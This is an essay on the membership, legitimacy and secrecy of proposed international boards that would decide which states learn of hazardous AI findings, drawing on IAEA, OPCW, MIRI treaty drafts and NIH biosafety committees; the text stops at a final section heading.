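# Who Should Decide Which States Learn of Hazardous AI Findings: Membership and Legitimacy of Need-to-Know Review Boards

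## What a need-to-know review board would do

A need-to-know review board would decide whether to release a hazardous finding about artificial intelligence (AI), who should receive it, how much detail to share, and how long the restriction should last. The phrase "need to know" comes from military and intelligence services, which share a secret only with people whose work requires it. Here the recipients are states. No international board held this power as of December 2026, though governments, company heads and researchers have called for parts of such a board.

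A hazardous finding is a result about AI whose details would help someone cause serious harm, such as an inexpensive way to give a model a dangerous ability. Researchers already call this an "information hazard", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as information that may be harmful to share. According to that report, scientists who study how far AI helps with biological or chemical weapons risk breaking national security laws or the weapons conventions, so they often test models on harmless stand-in tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system "could be sensitive to share". This distinction is useful because a method for raising a test score shows readers how to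 make a model do something, while the score shows only that the model can do it.

### The hospital case

In an invented example, a government testing institute examines a trained model that its developer has put online for anyone to download. The institute's staff find a cheap change that makes the model much better at breaking into hospital networks. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so the hospitals and their software suppliers must repair the weaknesses that the altered model exploits.

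The institute's own state wants to protect its hospitals, and its intelligence service may see the finding as a useful tool. The same is true of rival states. Poorer states run the same software with fewer people to repair it, and they may be the last to learn of the finding.

A board would first have to decide whether to release the finding or withhold it. If it withholds the finding, it must sort recipients into tiers of access, with everyone in a tier getting the same version. The top tier might be a few national institutes that receive full details because they need to reproduce the change and check that a repair works. Health ministries and software suppliers might receive a restricted version that omits the dangerous details but lists the affected products, the repairs and the signs of an attack. Others might get only a warning to update by a certain date, or nothing. An excluded state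 is one that has no seat on the board or receives less than the full finding. Such a state may still be well protected if the restricted version lets it repair its hospitals' systems in time.

Last, the board would decide when the restriction ends. It might end once most hospitals have installed the repair, or earlier if somebody else publishes the same change, since secrecy would then keep the information only from defenders.

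The most detailed written procedure for such choices is meant for research teams and gives states no role. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out four levels of disclosure: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that wants to restrict something must describe who could misuse it and how, estimate the likely harm, say whether redaction or controlled access would reduce that harm, name the level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. If any of the five is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. Most of this would carry over to a board, but vetting would be harder. A laboratory can check an outside researcher's credentials, whereas a board would have to decide whether a foreign government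 will use a finding to guard hospitals or to attack them.

A board also needs members and a way to keep secrets. A state may hold a designated seat, given for its technical capability or power, or an elected seat, filled by a vote of all member states, usually with regional quotas. The board protects the information it receives through a confidentiality system of secrecy grades, clearances, storage rules and penalties.

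### Why not publish, or let the finder decide?

Publishing a finding can help defenders. Hospital technicians and software suppliers can repair a weakness only if they know about it, and a board cannot know in advance who will find the best repair. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that restricting access concentrates power and that broad access to capable AI may speed the discovery of countermeasures. But it also argues that AI systems able to produce new knowledge quickly make the spread of dangerous information potentially irreversible. Whether publishing is better depends largely on whether defenders can act on the information faster than attackers. In the hospital case, attackers need only download a model and apply a cheap change, while defenders must update equipment in thousands of buildings, some of which cannot switch it off.

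*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for giving defenders in the United States a head start, and it borrows from how software companies handle reports of security flaws. Finders send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. In one worked example, which resembles the hospital case, evaluators discover a capability for cyberattack before a model's release, and the government and the developer use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The scheme shows that there is a workable option between publishing a finding and keeping it secret, but it does little for a hospital in a poorer state because the coordinator answers to one government.

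That limit is also a reason not to leave the choice to the finder. The testing institute may not know which countries run the affected software, or whether another institute has made the same discovery. If several have, the least cautious of them decides for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Finders also do not reliably come forward. *Coordinated Disclosure* points to disincentives for several types of finder, and warns that vague definitions could lead some companies to report everything for fear of liability and others to stay quiet for fear that a report falls outside legal protection. Finders may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to danger. Navaie worries that an exception for hazardous information, without rules on who applies it, becomes a cover for "selective opacity".

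Even if the finder is careful and honest, its decision can be democratically legitimate in one country yet affect people in another who had no part in it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described this problem in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), using the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could affect unemployment in France. Similarly, the testing institute's own parliament may have authorised everything it does, but the patients put at risk when it withholds a finding may live in other countries.

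### What existed in December 2026

Much of the diplomacy of autumn 2026 consisted of requests for parts of such a system. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. At a UN Security Council meeting that month, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Someone would still have to decide who receives information through such channels. In November the *Paris Declaration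 on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, stated that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

Some existing bodies do part of this work. National institutes test advanced models, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that it brings together 40 experts under a UN General Assembly mandate to assess the evidence. But the panel works in the open, whereas a need-to-know board would restrict which states see its findings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres describing the panel's July report as "available to every government".

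*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, lists eight functions for such institutions, among them building scientific consensus, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. It too omits control over hazardous findings, including deciding which states learn of them. Later treaty drafts come closer, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers having treaty authorities review certain research before publication.

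### What would make such a board legitimate

A board that tells some states about a finding and leaves out others needs the excluded states to accept the arrangement. A state that rejects it can try to steal the finding, rediscover it, or publish whatever it has learned. Whether an excluded state ought to accept the arrangement is a separate question from whether it will. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, distinguishes two corresponding senses of legitimacy and proposes a standard for the normative one. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right.

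Legitimacy in this sense gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply, which are reasons that hold whatever one thinks of a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has such a reason even when a rule seems silly. Most institutions also let members judge a rule on its merits, but an excluded state often cannot judge a need-to-know board's decision that way because it may not read the relevant file. That leaves the state with little besides content-independent reasons to comply, so the board depends on legitimacy more than most bodies do.

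Buchanan and Keohane reject the consent of states as the general source of an institution's right to rule, since many governments do not represent their people, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject global democracy, because there is no worldwide political community to practise it. They keep a presumption that an institution needs the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Even that consent is not enough, since a weak state may join only because staying out would do it too much harm. A poor country that had to accept the board's rules to get any warning at all would be consenting under that kind of pressure.

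Buchanan and Keohane add three substantive criteria to consent. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides goods people could not otherwise obtain, and that no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. Institutional integrity means that its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks and the UN's overseers did not follow its own accountability procedures. In their view, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the better it meets them.

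In the hospital case, the board provides comparative benefit if fewer hospitals suffer break-ins than would have if the institute had published the finding or told only its allies. It shows integrity if it lifts the restriction when it promised to. Outsiders can seldom check either point without the institution's help, so Buchanan and Keohane also require what they call epistemic virtues. The institution must produce reliable information for the actors it coordinates. It must give those who hold it to account the information they need, in a form they can use. It must also let outsiders learn enough to dispute who holds it to account and by what standards.

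Research on the European Union instead classifies legitimacy by its source. Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, in which decisions express the preferences of the people they bind, from output legitimacy, in which decisions serve those people's common interest. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process between the two, including its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. For a board, input legitimacy depends on which states take part, throughput legitimacy on how the board handles a case, and output legitimacy on whether the hospitals stay safe.

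Schmidt argues that input and output can make up for each other, so good results may excuse weak participation. Good procedure cannot make up for a failure of either, but bad procedure can discredit both. A small board of technically strong states would naturally point to its results to justify itself. But its successes would be attacks that never happened, and an excluded state cannot tell whether the board prevented an attack or nobody was going to make one. A secret board would therefore find it much harder to justify weak participation by its results than a central bank or a trade regulator, whose results appear in public figures.

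### The conflict with secrecy

All these standards depend on openness. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, states the requirement that the reasons for a decision be accessible to the people it binds. One of Rost's cases is COMPAS, a program with a trade-secret method that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost rates its legitimacy as "strained" (one author's judgement, offered for others to test) and thinks forced disclosure would fix most of the problem. A board cannot use that remedy on the hospital finding, because disclosure is the harm the board exists to prevent.

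Buchanan and Keohane ask for a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency", which leaves room for some secrecy. They argue that further public discussion can correct the ills of too much openness, whereas the public cannot respond to secret action by officials who do not answer to it. The first half of that argument fails for the hospital finding, because discussion cannot take back a published method of attack. The whole argument holds, however, for the board's membership, voting rules, criteria and timetable, as it does for any other institution. The natural conclusion is that a board may keep the finding secret but must be open about its own membership and procedures. Navaie's procedure does this with a public log that records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date of the next review and the names of those who signed.

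The board's log of decisions could reveal part of what the board is trying to keep secret. Attackers who read that the board has restricted a finding about hospital software would know where to start looking, and an entry vague enough to be safe may be too vague for anyone to dispute. Buchanan and Keohane also count on journalists, campaigners and independent experts to piece together scattered information about an institution, because officials who cannot predict what outsiders will work out have a reason to behave well. Outsiders could reconstruct a hazardous finding in the same way.

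The board could instead open its files to a few trusted overseers, but it might then be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane make this complaint about the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors. A board that answered only to the states already receiving full details would have the same problem, and the poorer state with the vulnerable hospitals would be no better off.

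Schmidt offers a test that requires disclosing only the reason for a secret, not the secret itself. Drawing on the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmidt distinguishes secrecy that manages a crisis defensively from secrecy that officials exploit to adopt policies they could not otherwise have adopted. The example of exploitation is the Greek bailout talks, where ministers from creditor countries extracted more from Greece behind closed doors than they could have in public. The hospital restriction could pass this test in its first month and fail it in its twelfth, though it would look the same to outsiders. While the repair is on its way, silence protects patients. Once the repair is available everywhere, continued silence may mainly benefit intelligence services that still find the method useful against hospitals slow to install it.

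## Which states would have seats

Members of a need-to-know review board have to read a finding before judging it, so each seat gives one more government the full details. The rule for filling seats therefore largely determines, before any vote, which states learn about the hospital weakness. Existing bodies and published proposals fill seats based on technical capability, regional representation, great-power consent or trust among allies, and several combine these criteria.

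### Seats for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, while a 35-member Board of Governors carries out the Agency's functions. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, some seats on the Board are designated and others are elected.

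Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area contains none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member there. The number of designated seats can therefore range from ten, if the ten states cover all eight areas, to seventeen, if they are all in one. In practice, three areas have contained none of the ten, so there are thirteen designated seats.

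The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and an elected member cannot win the same kind of seat again for the following term. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, Eastern Europe has three, the Middle East and South Asia area has two, and South East Asia and the Pacific and the Far East have one each. One of the remaining two seats goes to a state from any of the three Asian areas, and the other goes to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has no elected seats. Half of the 22 seats come up for election each year, and the winners in September 2025 included Belgium, Chile, Jordan and Niger, according to the IAEA (2025).

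Every Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present decides most matters. A designated member can therefore be outvoted, but unlike an elected member, it can keep its seat as long as the Board keeps designating it.

The best argument for designated seats is that a board cannot do its work without the states that hold the knowledge. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, quotes Belgium, a producer of nuclear raw materials, arguing in 1956 that without such producers "there would be no Agency". Much the same holds for hazardous findings, because states with strong testing institutes will make most of the discoveries and can keep them to themselves if a board gives them no say. These states also have the staff to reproduce the change to the hospital model and check that a repair works. A member without such staff would have to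 take another government's word for how dangerous the finding is.

Designation also lets a board seat a new power quickly. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an extra designated seat, and China has sat on the Board ever since. By then members had argued for seven years, without result, over adding a few elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. A country's standing in AI can change within a year or two, so a board that took decades to admit a new leader would soon lack some of the people best able to understand the findings it reviews.

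However, IAEA members have never agreed on how to measure "most advanced", and the outgoing Board still decides which states qualify. Egypt argued in the 1950s that states claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. In 1988, as Mayhew recounts, a working group tried apportioning seats by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw materials and financial contributions. It concluded that using any one of these as the standard was futile. In the 1990s a group of experts won fair support for a list of criteria for designation but could not agree on how to weight them.

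An AI board would face the same argument over computing power, the quality of a country's models and its number of skilled researchers. These measures do not all rank states in the same order, and none of them measures the ability to reproduce a dangerous change safely and test a repair, which the hospital case requires. A country can own large data centres but have nobody who does this work. A review board would do better to designate the states with the strongest testing institutes, and it could compare candidates by giving them all the same harmless practice task.

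### A board that stopped growing

In 1983 Egypt pointed out that the share of IAEA members with seats on the Agency's Board of Governors was shrinking. The Board had 23 seats for 60 members in 1957, 25 for 75 in 1963, and 34 for 103 in 1973. By 2025 the Agency had about 180 members, and the Board's 35 seats covered fewer than one in five.

The General Conference tried to correct this in October 1999 by adopting an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 of them designated and 25 elected. According to Mayhew, the amendment had not entered into force by September 2026. Two-thirds of all member states must accept it, and only 68 had done so by 2025. The number required rises as states join the Agency, and it went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. The number of acceptances grew by eight between 2017 and 2025, and at that pace the remaining 52 would take about half a century.

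A further condition of the amendment may be harder to meet. The Board must adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it, each by a 90 per cent majority. The obstacle is political. In 1998 Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a lasting peace in the region. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

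A state that belongs to no area cannot stand for election. The Agency's secretariat does not assign states to areas, and the existing members of an area may refuse a newcomer. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join an area and succeeded only after announcing, shortly before the 2025 General Conference, that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat. Twelve other states still had no area in 2026.

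An AI board could avoid some of this by assigning every state to a region before the first election, or by letting a state stand for election without one. It could also tie the number of seats to total membership, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982. The Agency would have divided its membership by an agreed number to get the number of seats, so that the Board would expand without an amendment. Members never adopted the idea, and it suits a secret board poorly because each added member is another possible source of leaks. A review board that has to stay small will seat a smaller share of states as more states join, and its founders should expect Egypt's complaint.

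### Seats for industry within each region

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning those weapons. According to its *Executive Council* page, the conference of member states, not the sitting council, elects all 41 council members, who rotate every two years. The treaty requires that membership reflect geography, the importance of each state's chemical industry, and political and security interests.

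Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the seats by region. The group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, has ten seats. Africa and Asia have nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five, while one more seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within each region, some seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industry according to published international data. There are sixteen such seats, with five in the Western group, four in Asia, three each in Africa and Latin America, and one in Eastern Europe.

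Seats that depend on technical weight make up 39 per cent of the OPCW council and 37 per cent of the IAEA Board. States compete worldwide for the IAEA's ten leading places, but only within their region for OPCW industry seats. Africa therefore gets three industry seats even if several European states with larger industries get none.

One argument for regional representation is that members know their own regions. A member from southern Africa is more likely than one from Western Europe to know which software the region's hospitals run and which hospitals cannot take a machine out of service for repair. Representation may also help a board's legitimacy in the sociological sense, since states that are not told of a finding will accept the restriction more readily if governments in a similar position have read the file and agreed to it. Niger made a related point about the IAEA in 1977. The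 United States wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography, and Niger replied that it would be absurd if the regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

Elections, though, can leave a powerful state without a seat. In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the OPCW council for the fourth time running, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). Russia's representative complained that states with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). Decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all council members, so a group of that size can block any of them by voting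 together.

Many governments would think Russia deserved to lose the election. But a state that can find and exploit weaknesses in hospital software keeps that ability after losing an election for a seat on a review board, and it then has less reason to respect the board's restrictions.

### Two drafts for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably lead to human extinction. MIRI has drafted two international agreements to prevent anyone from building it. Their councils would mostly enforce limits on AI training and computer chips, but both drafts also control research, which is similar to what a review board would do.

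The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposes a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) have designated seats, and the conference of all parties elects the other ten for two-year terms, with regional balance. No member has a veto. Most decisions, including approval of a short-notice inspection at a suspected site, need a majority. The council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the director-general or to exempt a type of AI work from the training limits. On technical changes, it seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes.

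The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration based on precedent. Like the IAEA's board, the council would mix designated and elected seats, but the designated seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council rather than to the most technically advanced states. The council would therefore not have to argue over which five states qualify. But those five hold their permanent places because of the settlement of 1945, and the criterion guarantees no seat to Germany, India, Japan or South Korea, however able they are to test AI. Correcting this later would be harder than at the IAEA, because the split between five designated and ten elected seats is in the main text, and a single objecting party could block an amendment. Only the regional division of the ten elected seats is in an annex that the conference can revise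 on the council's recommendation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must consent to any decision to act, and either can veto what the agreement's technical body does. The council can admit other states later.

They explain that decision-making power should match "the underlying geopolitical realities". Most frontier AI development takes place in the two countries, so no agreement would work without them, and rules are quicker to change when fewer parties have to consent. They would leave further council seats to negotiation because other powers, including the Security Council's other permanent members, will join only if the agreement serves their own security and economic interests. They also say that the council emulates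 the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is weak, since that Board has 35 members, elections and no vetoes.

The case for requiring great-power consent is still strong. A restriction on the hospital finding will fail if the United States or China ignores it, since each has laboratories that could probably rediscover the change and agencies that could use it. A veto also assures each government that the other cannot use a majority vote to make it reveal secrets, and without that assurance either might refuse to join.

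The drawback is that either government can keep everyone else uninformed. Under the rules in Scher and colleagues, a proposal fails if the two disagree, so one refusal would stop a warning to other countries' hospitals if the council had to approve it. An intelligence service that found the method useful would have to persuade only its own government to refuse. In the fifteen-member council, eight votes could send the warning despite that government's objection.

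#### Emergencies

When delay would create a security risk, both drafts let the director-general immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days. Keeping it in place longer requires a majority of the council under the treaty draft, and the approval of both the United States and China under the later agreement.

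This would suit the first weeks of the hospital case, when someone may have to stop publication the same day. But hospitals in dozens of countries may need more than thirty days to install a repair. Under the later agreement, a single government could then make the restriction lapse, even if every affected state still needed more time.

#### Who gets the information

The drafts also differ in who sees what developers report. In the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, a developer planning a medium-sized training run shows its code and data to the staff of a new international agency. The agency does not pass the details to other governments unless it decides the run breaks the treaty, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. In the later agreement, the technical body shares information about these runs with the United States and China, and inspectors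 from both countries must approve each run in writing. The two governments may also invite other states to a council discussion and give them the sensitive information they need to take part.

The treaty draft has a procedure for accidental findings like the hospital's. Each party sets up a national agency with a secure way to report and contain discoveries covered by the research restrictions, and these reports go to an international Research Controls division. Every party sends a representative to that division, but the draft has no rule about which representatives may read which reports. Unless the division made such a rule itself, the hospital finding could reach every participating government.

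The treaty draft covers better methods for training AI models, including methods for retraining finished ones, but excludes methods such as prompting (giving a model written instructions) that do not alter what the model learned in training. The restrictions would therefore probably apply to the finding in the hospital case if the change is a short round of extra training, but not if it is a set of written instructions, even though the danger to the hospitals is the same.

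The clause on release has a similar gap. It lets the director-general share detailed information with parties or the public when this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Break-ins at hospitals would almost certainly not meet that test. A review board would need a much lower threshold for warning people, since most hazardous findings will pose threats short of human extinction.

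### A coalition of allies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners built a global satellite communications network from 1964. Members' votes in Intelsat depended on how much they invested, and the United States began with a majority. Forethought's coalition would develop AI rather than review findings, so its membership rule applies to review boards only by analogy.

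Trust among allies has practical advantages for a review board. Many of these governments already exchange classified material through vetted staff and secure lines, so they could discuss the hospital finding the day it arrived. A leading state will also share information with a board it controls that it would withhold from one in which its rivals vote. If American laboratories and institutes make many of the important findings, an alliance board might learn of more of them than a universal one would.

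A board of allied states is weakest when the danger starts outside the alliance. If a Chinese company released the altered model, no member would have authority over the developer, and the board would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a weakness in a Chinese product. Telling Beijing could speed up the repair but would also reveal the method. An alliance has no agreed way to make that exchange, whereas a council that included both powers could at least discuss it directly.

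Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would keep it out of any body that admits only recognised states. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by their agreement without joining, much as it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would then have duties but no say over findings that endanger its own hospitals, whereas an alliance could more easily give it a seat.

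### Who would judge the hospital finding

To compare the formulas, suppose that the testing institute is Japanese, the company that released the model is Chinese, and the poorer state whose hospitals run the affected software is Zambia. Suppose also that the nuclear and chemical formulas count AI capability instead of nuclear technology and chemical industry.

| Formula | Japan (made the finding) | China (home of the developer) | Zambia (exposed hospitals) |
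|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Probably a designated seat | Designated seat | Might win an African seat for two years |
| OPCW council | Probably an Asian industry seat | Probably an Asian industry seat | Might win one of nine African seats for two years |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft | Might win one of ten elected seats | Designated seat, no veto | Might win one of ten elected seats |
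| Scher and colleagues | Only by invitation | Seat and veto | Only by invitation |
| Coalition of US allies | Probably a member | No seat | No seat unless the coalition admits it |

The United States is not in the table because it would almost certainly have a seat under all five formulas. It would read a finding about a model even though it had neither made the finding nor released the model.

Japan's position is stranger because its institute knows more about the weakness than anyone else, yet under the two MIRI drafts Japan might have no part in deciding how it is handled. The board depends on finders coming forward, and a government that expects to lose control of a discovery may prefer to keep quiet. A simple remedy would be to let the finder's state take part in its own case even if it has no seat.

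Zambia has no assured place under any formula. Rotation would eventually give it a seat, but a finding could arrive during a long wait for its turn. In 1977 Pakistan told the IAEA Board that the average interval between terms was more than nine years for states in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia, against less than six elsewhere. Between terms, Zambia would depend on its neighbours, which might serve it well if they ran the same software. A regional quota can offer a particular country little more than that in an urgent case.

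All five formulas ignore exposure, which is how much of the affected software a state's hospitals use and how hard it would be to repair. Exposure changes with every finding, so it cannot determine permanent seats, but it could determine which states join the discussion of a particular finding. The invitation clause in Scher and colleagues would allow this if the United States and China both wanted it. The IAEA has tried something similar. After another African candidate lost an election in 1961, its Board let two African states take part in its work with every right except a vote, and Ghana and Tunisia did so from the following year. Some members called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it.

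Zambia could still benefit from being able to speak to the board, even without a vote. Its officials could tell the board which machines their hospitals cannot switch off, and how long a repair would take, before the board set a date for telling everyone else about the weakness.

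## Who the individual reviewers would be

States with seats on a need-to-know review board could send delegates, who speak for their governments and vote as instructed. Alternatively, the board could appoint experts in a personal capacity, who give their own judgement and take no government's orders. Delegates cast the votes on the IAEA's Board of Governors and the OPCW's council because the members of those bodies are states, while most scientific panels rely on experts.

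### Delegates and independent experts

A Zambian delegate who had read the hospital finding could call the health minister that evening and promise that the ministry would install the repair by a certain date, whereas an independent Zambian scientist could only recommend the repair. Governments are also more willing to accept a result they helped to produce. For this reason, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recommended in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the UN involve its member states closely in writing reports on AI.

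Review by government delegates can be slow. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The whole process typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Hospitals waiting for a repair need an answer within days. Delegates would also make it harder for a board to keep findings secret, because their job includes reporting to their governments. If a delegate's government wants to use a finding against other countries' hospitals, the delegate has no proper ground for withholding it.

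Experts can work faster, go into more technical depth, and change their minds without asking a ministry. Pouget and colleagues propose that independent scientists lead a separate yearly assessment of the most advanced systems. But experts cannot commit a government to anything, and serving in a personal capacity does not release them from their country's laws. China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work. An American with a security clearance can go to prison for telling foreign colleagues what the US government knows about a weakness.

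The hospital case raises technical questions about whether the change to the model works and whether a redacted version would still reveal it, as well as the political question of whether to warn Beijing before the repair is ready. A board could have experts answer the technical questions in writing and let delegates vote based on that assessment, without showing them the method. Fewer governments would then hold the dangerous details, because a seat on the board would no longer automatically give access to them. The delegates would have to trust the experts who had read the full file, so the choice of experts would matter a great deal.

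### Biosafety committees

American universities and laboratories have decades of experience in choosing people for this kind of work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for research that combines genetic material from different sources. Institutions that do such research under the guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee review it, and there are now thousands of these committees.

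The NIH guidelines (2024) require a committee to have at least five members who together know the technology and can assess its risks to public health and the environment. For certain plant and animal experiments, the committee must also include someone who knows how to contain those organisms. An institution with high-containment laboratories must put its biological safety officer on the committee. NIH also recommends including a member of the laboratory's technical staff. An AI board could include technical staff too, because the engineer who altered the hospital model may know better than the institute's director how hard the change was to make.

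At least two members must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and environmental protection. They might be local health officials or people active in environmental causes. The nearest equivalent on an AI board would be someone who maintains hospital computers in an exposed country.

NIH also bars members from reviewing a project they have worked on, expect to work on, or have a direct financial interest in, although they may provide information the committee requests. Under this rule, the Japanese institute that made the hospital finding could explain its tests to the board but could not vote on what happens to them.

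Until 2025, outsiders generally had to ask an institution for its committee's minutes. Under the *Implementation Update* (NIH, 2025), which took effect on June 1 of that year, NIH posts the roster of every active committee registered with it, including each member's name and role, and expects institutions to post approved minutes online after any permitted redactions. Institutions may not redact members' names, according to NIH's template for the minutes (2025).

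NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and also cover other biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing organisms. The draft would keep the rule on two outside members and require institutions to leave minutes online for at least five years, according to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary by a research training provider. The comment period closed on October 19.

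Publishing reviewers' names would be riskier for an AI board than for a university committee, since a foreign intelligence service would learn whom to bribe or hack. But a capable service could probably identify the reviewers anyway, and outsiders cannot check them for conflicts of interest without knowing their names. On balance, the board should publish its roster but keep secret which reviewers hold copies of which file.

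### A national board with five members left

The United States also has a national board that advises the government on biological research open to misuse. It became known for its advice on two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. According to the charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board can have up to 25 voting members, who serve as individual experts. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints them for overlapping terms of up to four years and chooses the chair. Members may come from fields such as virology, plant health, law enforcement, intelligence and scientific publishing.

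Eight government departments and offices, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, must each have at least one non-voting member on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). These officials serve alongside independent experts, but only the experts vote. The board only advises, so the government can reject its recommendations.

By September 2026 NIH listed only five voting members of NSABB, a board designed for 25, along with eleven non-voting officials. A quorum is a majority of the voting members the Secretary has actually appointed, so three people could act for the board. The charter expects about three meetings a year, but the most recent meeting listed was in November 2024. NIH still displayed a charter filed in April 2024, which ends after two years unless the government renews it. The board's current assignment is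 to advise the government on how to reduce the risks from AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including the information hazards of publishing such research.

A government can also remove all of a board's members at once. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed every member of the National Science Board, a separate body that approves the National Science Foundation's strategic budget and major programmes. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, called this the latest example of the administration's elimination of outside advisory committees in the science agencies. An expert whom a minister can dismiss at will has a reason to vote as a government delegate would. Reviewers on an international board would need fixed terms that their home governments could not cut short.

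Experience with the local committees and NSABB doesn't show whether such rules would work between rival states, because all the members work under one country's laws and NIH can make compliance a condition of its funding. A university committee can also refuse to approve an experiment, since it reviews its own institution's research. An AI board might have to review a Japanese finding about a Chinese model without similar power over either government.

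The local committees can also publish much of their work because they mostly discuss how to contain organisms, whereas a written description of the hospital finding is itself dangerous. They can recruit outside members more easily too, because the community those members represent is the laboratory's neighbours. The people exposed to the hospital finding are patients in dozens of countries, and there is no established way to choose two people to speak for them.

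### Experts chosen by the UN and by governments

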